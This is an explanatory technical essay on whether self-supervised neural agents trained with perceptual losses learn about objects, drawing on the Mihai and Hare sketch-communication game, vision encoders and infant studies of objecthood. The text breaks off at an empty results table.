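# Whether self-supervised agents trained with perceptual losses learn about objects, and how to test it

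## Background: learning without labels and comparing images by their features

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data, and how much such networks learn about objects is an open question. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, studied a game in which one network draws a photograph and another has to identify the photograph from the drawing. The game used no labels, but the drawings came to show what kind of object was in the photograph when a perceptual loss was added. This loss is a training penalty that compares two images by their features in a pretrained network.

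Whether an agent trained with a perceptual loss has learned about objects depends a good deal on where the loss's features came from and on what test we accept.

### Encoders, patches and attention

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives and passes them on. These new numbers are the representation of the image at that layer, and each one is a feature. An encoder is the part of a network that produces a representation for another part to use, such as a classifier or, in the drawing game, a module that places lines on a canvas.

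A representation contains no information about an image that is not already in its pixels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as raw code. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the photograph helps someone who must quickly decide whether to run. Learning about objects therefore means putting information about them into a form that later stages can easily use.

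Many image encoders are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, layer after layer. VGG16, the encoder in the first drawing agents, is one. Its standard version learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 classes.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels with P = 16 gives 196. The network multiplies the list of each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a feature vector of fixed length, then adds a learned vector that depends on the patch's position. It also processes an extra vector, the class token, alongside the patch vectors. The class token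 belongs to no patch, and its value at the last layer serves as a summary of the whole image.

Patches exchange information through attention. From the vector of each patch the network computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, each with its own learned matrix. The weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j* is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

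where $q_i$ is the query of patch *i*, $k_j$ the key of patch *j*, and *d* the length of these vectors. The weights of each patch add up to one. The network takes the sum of all the values, weighted in this way, and adds it to the vector of patch *i*. If a patch on a bird's wing gives a large weight to a patch on its tail, the wing's vector afterwards contains something about the tail. Each layer runs several such computations in parallel, and the standard "Base" model stacks twelve layers.

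Nothing in this design groups patches into objects. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position vectors do not encode which patches are neighbours at the start of training, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from scratch. If the head and tail of one animal end up with related features, either the network learned that relation during training or the two parts look alike.

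### Training without labels

In supervised training, people supply the right answers. Self-supervised training computes its targets from the data, usually through a pretext task, a term used in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023). The procedure removes or changes something in an unlabelled image and trains the network to restore it or to work out what changed. Early pretext tasks included adding colour to grey photographs, detecting how far a picture had been turned, and putting shuffled pieces back in place. Researchers mainly wanted the representation the network learned, because it was useful for other tasks. Some pretext tasks plausibly encourage the network to learn about objects. Colouring a photograph well requires some information about where one object ends and the next begins, and researchers used colouring as an early route to segmenting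 objects.

### Measuring the difference between two images

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Training reduces this number by making small changes to the network's weights. When the output and target are both images, the obvious choice is the pixel loss. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, define it as the squared difference between the two images, averaged over all pixels and colour channels. They point out a weakness of this loss, which is that it can be large even when the images differ only by a one-pixel shift that a person would hardly notice.

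A perceptual loss compares features instead. Both images pass through a pretrained network with frozen weights, the loss network, and the loss is the distance between the two sets of features. In its general form:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{w_l}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\lVert \hat{\phi}^{(l)}_{ij}(x)-\hat{\phi}^{(l)}_{ij}(y)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two images (in the drawing game, a photograph and its sketch), and *l* runs over the chosen layers of the loss network. Layer *l* produces a grid of feature vectors, $H_l$ high and $W_l$ wide, and $\phi^{(l)}_{ij}(x)$ is the vector at row *i* and column *j* for image *x*. The hat marks a vector scaled to length one, so that only its direction counts. The double bars with the small 2s denote the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. Dividing by $H_l W_l$ averages the sum over positions, and the weight $w_l$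 sets how much the layer counts. In a network like VGG16, where the features are never negative, each position contributes between 0, when the two vectors point the same way, and 2, when they share no active features.

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Learning to Draw*, apply this formula to five layers of VGG16, from shallow to deep. Other versions differ slightly. Johnson and colleagues, for example, leave out the scaling to length one. The choice of layer has larger effects. When Johnson and colleagues searched for an image whose early-layer features matched those of a given photograph, the two were almost indistinguishable. Matching deeper layers kept the content and layout but lost colour, texture and exact shape. Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, compared 14 ImageNet-trained networks at four layers each and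 found the layer at least as important as the network. They also found that being a better classifier does not make a network better for computing the loss. The old VGG networks, which classify roughly 70% of ImageNet images correctly, did best overall, ahead of newer ones that reach nearly 79%.

Some evidence supports the name "perceptual". Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements. For each one, a person looked at a small crop of an image and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Feature distances from three ImageNet classifiers agreed with these judgements 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance and 50% for guessing. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the features closed between a third and a little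 over half of the gap between pixel distance and human consistency. Networks trained on pretext tasks did about as well as the classifiers, while networks with random weights barely improved on older measures such as pixel distance, so some training seems to be necessary, but it doesn't have to use labels.

Zhang and colleagues used crops of only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to focus the judgements on low-level similarity rather than on what the picture showed. Their result supports using feature distance to measure damage to an image, such as blur or noise. The claim that two images with similar features show the same kind of object needs separate evidence.

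Similarity also depends on what is being compared. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of a red circle, which could be judged more like a red square or more like a blue circle. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), including Zhang, gathered about a million human judgements, most of which compared images in one named respect, such as colour, pose or background. They object that the usual distances reduce all these respects to one number.

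For visible damage, though, feature distances have kept improving. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) computes a distance from the frozen features of DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and uses human judgements only to choose the distance's settings. On pairs of distorted images with equal pixel error, this distance matched people's preferences 79.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for pixel error, which is close to chance.

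### Frozen features and learned features

Pihlgren and colleagues rightly complain that the field uses its terms inconsistently. In the broad sense, a perceptual loss is any loss meant to approximate some aspect of human perception, with or without a neural network. In the narrow sense, which applies from here on, it must use a loss network that was trained beforehand and then frozen.

The restriction matters because many self-supervised methods also measure errors between features, but the network is still learning those features. A frozen loss network brings in whatever it learned earlier, whether from labels or not. Johnson and colleagues count this as an advantage because it permits "the transfer of semantic knowledge from the loss network" to the new one, but it is an obvious problem for a claim that knowledge of objects arose without labels.

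A network that predicts its own features has no such outside source, but it could make every prediction correct by giving all images the same features. Researchers call this collapse, and these methods need a way to prevent it.

### How DINO, MAE and CLIP learn

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, a method of this self-predicting kind that trains two copies of one encoder, a student and a teacher. The procedure takes two large crops and several small ones from each photograph, and randomly alters their colour and sharpness. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all of them. Each copy converts its summary of a crop into a list of positive numbers that add up to one, and training adjusts the student so that its list for one crop matches the teacher's list for another crop of the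 same photograph. Only the student trains on the loss. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, updated after each step by $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, where $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$ are the weights of teacher and student and $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. To prevent collapse, the procedure subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs, so that no single output dominates, and sharpens them, so that they do not all become equal.

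DINOv2 adds a patch-level task in which the student has to match the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained the method with components removed and measured how well patch features could locate the same part, such as a wheel, on two objects of the same kind. Training with two large crops of the same photograph gave a score of 31.2%, against 32.0% for the full DINO recipe. Adding the hidden-patch task raised the score to 42.5%, but that task alone gave only 6.8%.

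*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains MAE, the masked autoencoder, with a pixel loss. MAE removes 75% of an image's patches at random and passes only the rest to the encoder. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output and a placeholder for each missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the missing patches, and the decoder is discarded after training. He and colleagues remove so many patches because a network can fill in a single missing patch by continuing the lines and textures around it. They argue that with most of the image missing, the network needs some understanding of the whole scene. MAE is a useful comparison for the drawing result because any knowledge of objects in its encoder arose without a perceptual loss.

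CLIP learns from images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. At each step, the encoders turn a batch of N = 32,768 images and their N texts into vectors. Training raises the similarity between the vectors of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs.

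Researchers disagree about whether CLIP counts as self-supervised. Radford and colleagues cite four earlier papers on learning from images with text, each of which uses a different term for its method: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Nobody labelled CLIP's images for the purpose, but people wrote the accompanying texts, which often name the objects in the picture. An encoder trained this way is therefore poor evidence that knowledge of objects can arise without labels. Mihai and Hare used such an encoder in some of their drawing agents.

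Researchers often use a probe to find out what any of these encoders has learned. A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen representation to test whether a given property, such as the kind of object in the image, can be read from it. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes, compare them to thermometers because training a probe leaves the network unchanged.

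## Stating what would count as objectness

Mihai and Hare (2021) concluded that perceptual losses lead to "a notion of objectness being a key feature" of what the sketches convey. Their evidence was that a classifier could often identify the kind of thing in the photograph from the sketch alone. Conveying what kind of thing is shown is one meaning of objectness, and probably the easiest to test. Other researchers use the word for separating a thing from its background, or for working out which parts belong together, and the classifier evidence doesn't bear on either. Anyone testing a claim about objectness therefore has to decide first which meaning to test.

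### Four senses of the word

"Objectness" usually has one of four meanings, and each corresponds to a question we can ask about a representation. Below, $z_i$ is the feature vector of patch *i*, and $z$ is all the feature vectors of one image.

- Category: a function $c(z)$ gives the kind of object in the image, such as "car".
- Figure and ground: a function $f(z_i)$ gives 1 if patch *i* lies on a thing and 0 if it lies on the surroundings.
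- Binding: a function $b(z_i, z_j)$ gives 1 if patches *i* and *j* lie on the same individual object, and 0 otherwise.
- Persistence: a function $p(z_i^{t}, z_j^{t'})$ gives 1 if patch *i* at time *t* and patch *j* at a later time *t'* lie on the same individual object, and 0 otherwise.

A representation has objectness in one of these senses if researchers can fit a simple function of that form on some images and it gives the right answers on others. The function has to be simple because a large enough network could compute the first three answers from the raw pixels of a photograph and the fourth from raw video. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, warns that a powerful probe can fit structure that the features do not make readily available. A good claim therefore names the kind of function in advance, such as linear. If functions of that kind fail, the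 claim is wrong, though a more complex function might still succeed.

The evidence for category is that $c$ correctly labels new photographs, including ones with unusual backgrounds. If every boat in a collection floats on water, $c$ can output "boat" based on the water. If accuracy falls to chance when someone pastes the boats onto streets, the representation encodes the scene and the claim about objects is wrong. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the representation encodes where the boat is, because $c$ gives a single label for the whole image.

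Testing whether a representation separates figure from ground requires an answer for every patch. Good evidence would be a map of $f$ that follows the outlines of things, including kinds of things that were absent when researchers fitted $f$. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so $f$ supports the claim only if it scores better than a rule that marks the middle of every picture. A representation can pass this test without encoding category, just as a person can see that something is standing on the lawn without being able to tell what it is.

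Binding concerns whether a pair of patches belongs to the same object. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, point out that methods for finding objects with self-supervised vision transformers mostly either detect one object per image or lump together all the objects of a category. Neither of these amounts to binding. The most informative pairs are two distant patches on one object and two neighbouring patches on separate objects that look alike. If $b$ fails on these pairs and does well on the rest, it measures closeness or resemblance. The answers must also be consistent, so if a wheel belongs with a door and the door with a bonnet, the wheel must belong with the bonnet. Binding doesn't distinguish figure from ground, since a function could group all the patches of sky without marking the sky as background.

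An encoder that processes one photograph at a time cannot have persistence on its own. The system needs a memory or must take in several frames together. The obvious test is to move one of two look-alikes behind an obstacle and check whether the system can still tell them apart when both are back in view. A system that succeeds only when the objects look different is recognising them afresh by appearance each time.

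Representing an object as persisting does not require categorizing it, as an experiment with infants shows. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes how Xu and Carey had a toy duck and a child's shoe emerge one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed, ten-month-olds did not look longer at one object than at two, as if they had no expectation about the number, even though they had noticed that the duck and the shoe differed. In a similar experiment with two screens and a visible gap between them, infants did expect two objects. The infants tracked objects by where and how the objects moved, and did not use the difference between a duck and a shoe to work out how many there were.

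### Whether the system uses the information

A probe can show that a system's features contain information, but not that the system uses it. This applies to all four senses. The usual test for use is to remove the information from the features and measure how the system's performance changes. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Kording and colleagues, 2025) did this for binding and found that performance dropped. Such a test needs a control that removes a similar amount of unrelated information, because almost any damage to a network lowers its performance.

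Mihai and Hare write that successful communication clearly does not require the category, and they call it a side effect of the perceptual loss. Their result therefore concerns what a sketch shows and does not establish what the receiver relies on.

| Sense | Test | Case that separates it from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Read the kind of object from the features, with unusual backgrounds | Water alone gives away "boat", with no outline of the boat |
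| Figure and ground | Mark each patch as thing or surroundings, and beat a rule that marks the middle | Two identical cars side by side: every patch on either car is figure |
| Binding | Decide whether two patches share an object, with look-alikes present | Identical cars pass through a tunnel: each is whole in every frame, but which is which? |
| Persistence | Follow one of two look-alikes behind an obstacle | A probe can locate a hidden ball, but the agent searches elsewhere |
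| Use (a separate question) | Remove the information and measure performance | |

### What psychologists count as an object

Psychologists have argued about objects for much longer than computer scientists have. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) ask what an object is to an agent, rather than what objects really are. They compare three traditions, none of which starts from category.

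Max Wertheimer and the other Gestalt psychologists held that people organise what they see into the most regular arrangement available. On this view, an object is a group of elements that belong together because they are close, similar, symmetrical or parallel, or because their edges line up or enclose a shape. Rutar and colleagues report that no single cue is essential and that some combinations give a stronger impression of an object than others. Still pictures contain all of these cues, so a network trained only on photographs could in principle learn to use them.

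Developmental psychologists give more weight to motion. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, proposed that infants divide a scene into cohesive, bounded and persisting bodies according to four principles:

- Cohesion: two points on visible surfaces lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them.
- Boundedness: two points lie on distinct objects only if no such path links them.
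- Rigidity: perceivers interpret objects as moving rigidly if such an interpretation exists.
- No action at a distance: perceivers interpret separated objects as moving independently if such an interpretation exists.

The principles came out of experiments on what infants look at. In one, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was behind a block until their looking time had halved. They then saw either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at whatever seems new. If the visible ends of the rod had moved together, the infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had perceived one connected rod. They did so whether or not the ends matched in colour and texture. If the rod had stayed still, they looked equally at both displays. Adults also used the static cues that the Gestalt psychologists described.

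Younger infants, at three months, treated two stationary objects that touched as one unit, even though the objects differed in colour, texture and shape. These infants would do badly on a binding test made of still photographs, yet they could separate the same objects once one moved relative to the other. A network's failure on still photographs is similarly weak evidence about what it would do with video.

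Spelke acknowledges that her principles cannot separate a horse from its rider, because the two touch and move together. She suggests that perceivers find such boundaries by recognising familiar kinds of objects. Category may therefore help with binding in people, which is one more reason to test the two separately in a machine.

In the enactive tradition, to perceive an object is to perceive what one could do with it. These possibilities, called affordances, depend on the perceiver's body. In an example from Rutar and colleagues, a person sees a cup as something to drink from, while for a spider an empty cup is a refuge from a toad and a full one is a drowning hazard. An experiment by Tucker and Ellis supports a link between perception and action. They asked people to press a left or right button according to whether a pictured object was upright or upside down. People responded faster when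 the object's handle pointed towards the hand they had to use, although the handle was irrelevant to the task.

This account is of little use for testing an image encoder, which has no body and takes no actions. It is more useful for agents that act, where applying it is close to testing whether the agent uses what it represents. Rutar and colleagues also criticise existing AI benchmarks for testing each ability in isolation. For example, an agent given ready-made outlines of objects avoids much of the difficulty. Their criticism is fair, but it applies more to sweeping conclusions about "object understanding" than to claims about one specified sense of the term.

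### The Spelke object

Computer scientists have turned the developmental account into a working definition. A Spelke object is a collection of physical stuff that moves together under everyday actions. Chen and colleagues define it for two pieces of stuff, *a* and *b*. The pieces belong to the same Spelke object if and only if, for any sequence of actions that keeps one of them moving,

$$\frac{\lVert m_{b\mid a}\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}\approx 0,$$

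where $m_{b\mid a}$ is the motion of *b* relative to *a* and $m$ is the overall motion. The definition is about what would happen under every such action, so a single video cannot settle it. A robot's gripper and the lid it carries move together on film, but they are two objects because the gripper can let go. The actions also depend on who performs them. Chen and colleagues mention a pair of human hands and a robotic gripper as examples, and something too heavy for either might still move under a crane.

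Taken literally, "any sequence of actions" is so strict that a dog would be several objects, because its leg can swing while its body stays still. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) nevertheless counts dogs and people as Spelke objects, and allows for pairs of points that move together only some of the time. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) uses the softer wording of things that "reliably move together" when forces act on them. This wording suits tests that include animals, provided the tester states how reliably the parts must move together.

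Venkatesh and colleagues built their test images from photographs in which people had already outlined the contents. They discarded regions such as sky and ground, then removed things that do not move in practice, including kitchen sinks and traffic signs, so a system gets no credit for outlining a sink, even perfectly. That is reasonable if the system is meant to guide a robot's hand, but it would make little sense for judging whether a drawing shows a sink.

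### Hard cases

Two identical cars parked side by side are the best test of binding. A function that compares appearance will match the left car's door with the right car's door, but it will seem to work on any photograph with only one car. Spelke's cohesion principle correctly separates the cars as long as there is a gap between them. Singal found that probes for binding in vision transformers separate two objects of the same class less reliably than two objects of different classes.

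A mug and its handle can reasonably be counted as one object or two. The handle has its own name and use, but it moves with the mug, so together they form one Spelke object. Some segmentation systems outline even smaller parts. Venkatesh and colleagues show that SAM, a widely used one, picks out logos on bottles and the lenses of cameras. A tester has to decide whether to count whole objects or parts before scoring, because otherwise a system that correctly treats the mug as one object may be marked wrong.

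When a tree trunk hides the middle of a dog, patches of the tree separate the two visible halves in the image. A system can identify the category from the head alone, but binding requires it to join the halves across the trunk. The Gestalt cues favour joining them if the fur matches and the outline of the back continues. Spelke's principles don't determine whether the halves belong together until the dog moves. A fair test would include a second picture with the front of one dog and the back of another, because a system that joins any two patches of brown fur would pass if tested only on the first. For experiments with motion, inanimate things are a safer choice than animals, because Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core Systems in Human Cognition*, report that infants expect objects to be cohesive and to move along continuous paths, but do not expect either of agents.

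A heap of sand can pass for an object in two of the senses, because it stands out from the floor and has a recognisable kind. It isn't a Spelke object, because a push scatters it. In *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count*, Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002) compared real sand with a solid, sand-coated object that looked like a pile of sand when at rest. Eight-month-olds watched one item arrive on a stage, and then a second arrive after a screen had gone up. They expected to find two solid piles when the screen came down, but showed no such expectation for sand poured from a cup, even in an easier version with two screens. The resting scenes looked the same, so the difference must have come from what the infants had seen or felt the material do earlier. The same design would work equally well for testing an agent's memory of objects.

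Anderson, Hespos and Rips (2018), in *Five-month-old infants have expectations for the accumulation of nonsolid substances*, found that five-month-olds expect one poured cup of sand to make one pile, and two cups poured in separate streams to make two. Hespos, Götz and Grootswagers (2025), in *A world of things and stuff*, describe scans of adults' brains in which videos of solid objects and videos of liquids or grains activated different subregions of the same visual areas, suggesting that adults process things and stuff somewhat differently. A heap of sand is therefore a poor general test of objectness but a good test of whether a system distinguishes things from stuff.

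If a test includes a flock of birds, the tester should say whether two patches on different birds count as "same" or "different". Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' metaphysics*, use the philosophers' term "sortal" for a concept that supplies criteria for telling individuals apart and for calling something the same one. "Bird" and "flock" are both sortals, so the count depends on which one the tester uses. People can treat a group as a unit. According to Science News' *Numbers in Mind*, infants who had grown tired of watching two moving groups of dots looked longer at four groups, and the number of dots in each group didn't seem to matter. VanMarle and Scholl (2003), in *Attentive tracking of objects versus substances*, found that adults can follow several loose collections at once, but not things that pour from place to place. Scoring for individual birds is the stricter choice, since a system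 can group the whole flock by resemblance.

A photograph filled by one face has the opposite problem: every patch is figure, and every pair of patches belongs to the same person. A function that always outputs 1 would score perfectly on figure and ground and on binding, whatever the representation contained. Close-ups can be used to test category, but they should not be used to test figure and ground or binding.

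## The drawing agents from which the claim comes

The drawings behind the claim about objectness come from a guessing game between two neural networks, a sender and a receiver. In earlier versions by other researchers, the sender composed messages from tokens, arbitrary symbols that acquire meaning only through training. People find such messages hard to interpret. Mihai and Hare replaced them with line drawings, which people might be able to read directly.

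### One round of the game

Most of the experiments used STL-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cars, ships, birds and dogs. One round of the basic game has five steps:

1. The procedure picks 100 photographs at random and makes one of them the target.
2. The sender receives the target and outputs the end points of 20 straight lines.
3. A renderer draws the lines in black on a white canvas.
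4. The receiver gets the drawing and all 100 photographs, and gives each photograph a score.
5. The photograph with the highest score counts as the receiver's choice.

The communication rate is the share of rounds in which the receiver chooses the target. Mihai and Hare measured it on photographs they had kept out of training. Guessing would give 1%.

Both agents process images with the same frozen encoder, VGG16 cut off after its last convolutional layer. It converts a 96-by-96-pixel photograph into a 6-by-6 grid with 512 features at each position, or 18,432 numbers in total. A learned matrix in the sender reduces these to 64 numbers, which a network of three small layers converts into 80 coordinates, two for each end of each line. The coordinates run from −1 at one edge of the canvas to 1 at the opposite edge.

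An ordinary drawing program makes each pixel either black or white, so a slight shift of a line often changes nothing and gives training no hint of which way to move it. Mihai and Hare therefore use a renderer that also shades the pixels around each line:

$$R_i(p)=\exp\left(-\frac{D_i(p)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad S(p)=\prod_{i=1}^{20}\bigl(1-R_i(p)\bigr)$$

Here $D_i(p)$ is the distance from pixel *p* to the nearest point of line *i*, and $R_i(p)$ is the amount of ink the line leaves there. $S(p)$ is the pixel's brightness in the finished drawing, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The constant $\sigma^2=0.0005$ sets the thickness of the lines. On a 96 by 96 pixel canvas, a pixel on a line is black, one a step away has a brightness of about 0.6, and one two steps away is almost white, at 0.97. Because the brightness changes smoothly as an end point moves, training can propagate an error in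 the receiver's scores back through the drawing to the coordinates.

The receiver passes the drawing and each photograph through VGG16 and then through a small learned network, which produces a vector of 64 numbers for each image. The score $x_j$ of photograph *j* is the dot product of its vector with the drawing's vector. The game loss is a hinge loss, which compares the target's score $x_y$ with all the others:

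$$\ell_{\text{game}}=\sum_{j\neq y}\max(0,\;1-x_y+x_j)$$

A wrong photograph adds nothing to the loss if it scores at least 1 below the target. If the target scores 3, for example, a wrong photograph with a score of 1.5 adds nothing, and one with a score of 2.6 adds 0.6. Training adjusts the small networks of both agents together to reduce this sum, while VGG16 stays fixed. The basic game doesn't use the photographs' labels, although VGG16 had been trained on labelled photographs beforehand.

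### Codes that people cannot read

In the doctoral thesis *Emergent Visual Communication*, which includes these experiments, Mihai (2022) reports that with the game loss alone, the receiver chose the right photograph 71.8% of the time on average over ten training runs. The resulting drawings look like random lines to a person.

Mihai and Hare compare the drawings to hash codes. A hash code is a short string that a program computes from a file. Different files almost always get different strings, so the string identifies the file, but nobody can tell from the string what the file contains. An unreadable drawing can identify a photograph in the same way, provided the sender and receiver have trained together.

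### What a perceptual loss changes

In their first drawing paper, Mihai and Hare added to the game loss a perceptual loss that compares the drawing with the photograph at five layers of VGG16. The drawings then showed some of the object's form. The agents drew some kinds of objects much better than others, and their animals and birds remained hard to recognise. Their communication rate was 69.6%. The rate varied by several points between training runs, so the added loss lowered it little, if at all.

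The second paper compared two added losses. One is again the layer-by-layer distance between features, with every layer weighted equally. The paper also tried replacing VGG16 with CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

The other loss follows CLIPDraw, a method by Kevin Frans and colleagues for drawing pictures from a text description. It uses a single layer near the end of the encoder. With $S$ for the sketch, $I$ for the photograph and $f$ for the layer's output, the loss is

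$$\ell_{\text{clipdraw}}(S,I)=-\sum_{t\in T}\frac{f(t(S))\cdot f(I)}{\lVert f(t(S))\rVert\,\lVert f(I)\rVert}$$

Each *t* randomly distorts the sketch by tilting it as if seen from another angle, then resizing and cropping it. *T* contains four of these distortions. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Mihai and Hare report that without the distortions this loss does not produce sketches that look like the photograph. A likely reason is that a meaningless arrangement of lines can produce the right features by chance, but seldom still does after it is tilted and cropped.

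The agents' communication rates in the second paper, again with 100 photographs, were as follows:

| Encoder | Game loss alone | Layer-by-layer loss added | Distorted-sketch loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 75.7% | 72.1% | 51.8% |
| CLIP's image encoder | 69.8% | 63.4% | 61.1% |

Both added losses made the drawings more recognisable but lowered the agents' success, sometimes by a lot. With VGG16, the distorted-sketch loss lowered it by 24 points. The drawings made with CLIP's encoder resembled their subjects most. CLIP was also the classifier behind Mihai and Hare's remark about objectness. People who took the receiver's place also did better when the sender had trained with an added loss.

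### How much information a drawing carries

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one photograph out of 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and naming one of ten kinds of object gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A receiver given only the information that the target shows a ship still has to choose among about ten photographs of ships, so it would be right about 10% of the time.

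This limit applies to other codes too. If the sender has only *M* distinguishable drawings for a set of 100 photographs, the receiver can choose at most *M* different photographs, so the communication rate cannot exceed *M*/100. A rate of 70% therefore requires at least 70 distinguishable drawings, or log₂ 70 ≈ 6.1 bits, nearly twice what the names of the ten kinds provide.

Mihai and Hare leave open what the rest of the information is. It could be something a person might mention, such as the direction a ship is facing, or it could be a hash code, or some of each. In either case, the communication rate is no evidence that a drawing conveys the kind of object. For example, when Mihai and Hare ran the game with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the agents succeeded 98.9% of the time, as Mihai reports. Every photograph showed a face, so naming the kind of object would have given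 the receiver no information.

### Which features give the drawings their form

To find out which of VGG16's features make the drawings recognisable, Mihai and Hare applied the perceptual loss to one of its five blocks of layers at a time. With the loss on the first or second block alone, the drawings were unrecognisable. They became more structured as the loss moved from block 3 to block 5. This fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that early features preserve the colour and texture of photographs, while deeper ones keep mainly content and layout. Twenty black lines cannot reproduce a photograph's colour or texture, so a loss on early features does little to guide the drawing.

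The deepest features gave structured drawings, but the agents communicated least successfully with them. The communication rates for blocks 1 to 5 were 68.4%, 69.6%, 71.1%, 76.4% and 60.5%. Drawings also looked easier to recognise as the number of lines rose from 5 to 50, but the rate was 73.4% with 5 lines and 69.2% with 50. When Mihai and Hare used dots instead of lines, ten meaningless dots gave a rate of 75%, while 100 dots began to show outlines and gave 66%. They tested only one of these comparisons on people, between 20 and 50 lines. In the basic game, people who got no feedback did about equally well with both. Informal impressions of the drawings are therefore not enough, and anyone repeating the work should have people or an independent classifier rate all of them.

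In another experiment, Mihai and Hare used only the first four blocks, and the communication rate fell to 19.1%. With only the first three it fell to 1%, which is chance, even though a perceptual loss on the first block alone had left the rate at 68.4%. The results probably differ because Mihai and Hare made this change in both agents. The receiver has no perceptual loss, so the change must have cut down the agents' encoders as well. The agents then had only early features for playing the game, and training failed. A test of a perceptual loss should keep the encoder the same while the loss changes.

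The same problem affects their experiment on shape. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture more than by shape. To counter this, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting ImageNet's photographs in the styles of various paintings, so that texture was no longer a reliable clue. Mihai and Hare compared VGG16 networks trained on each version. For photographs from Caltech-101, which has 101 object categories, the shape-biased network produced drawings that followed the object's overall form more closely, especially for faces. The communication rate hardly changed, at 77.1% compared with 78.5%.

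The difference was more striking for CelebA. With ordinary ImageNet weights, the drawings all had much the same structure, varying slightly in ways that seemed to follow the pose of the head. With the shape-biased weights, the drawings clearly showed the pose, as well as hairstyles, hats and glasses. The communication rates were 98.9% and 99.6% respectively. The experiment shows that pretraining affects the drawings a great deal. But because VGG16 served as both the agents' encoder and the loss network, changing its weights changed both, so the experiment cannot determine whether the improvement came from the encoder or the loss.

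### Dog-like drawings of faces

A drawing can look like one thing and convey information about another. In a further experiment with CelebA, Mihai and Hare replaced the perceptual loss with a penalty that pulled every drawing towards the same picture of a dog. With the penalty at full strength, the drawings looked like dogs, but the receiver still chose the right face 69.2% of the time. At a hundredth of that strength, the rate was 98.9%. All the drawings shared the resemblance to a dog, so it cannot have helped the receiver, which must have relied on small differences between the drawings.

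The same could be true of a drawing that looks like a car. The perceptual loss explains why it looks like a car, whether or not the receiver uses that resemblance. To find out whether it does, a tester could redraw the car twice, first keeping its recognisable shape but removing its small deviations, then keeping the deviations but removing the shape. Mihai and Hare propose similar future work to find out which strokes contribute to which part of the meaning.

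The agents' drawings also depend on the images they trained on. When Mihai and Hare tested agents trained only on faces with photographs from STL-10, the drawings still looked like faces, whatever was in the photograph. The communication rate was 15.8% with the ordinary weights and 30% with the shape-biased ones, far below the usual level but well above the 1% expected from guessing. When they moved agents from STL-10 to Caltech-101, the rate was 26.7% for those trained with the perceptual loss and 22.2% for those trained without it. A small part of the code therefore works outside the training collection, and the perceptual loss may help a little.

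### Games that reward naming the kind of object

Mihai and Hare also changed the game so that the kind of object mattered more. In these object-oriented versions, the receiver chooses from ten photographs, one of each kind. In one version the target is the very photograph that the sender received. In the other it is a different photograph of the same kind of thing, so the sender might draw one dog and the receiver would have to pick another. Mihai gives these rates for STL-10:

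| Game | Photographs to choose from | Game loss alone | Perceptual loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
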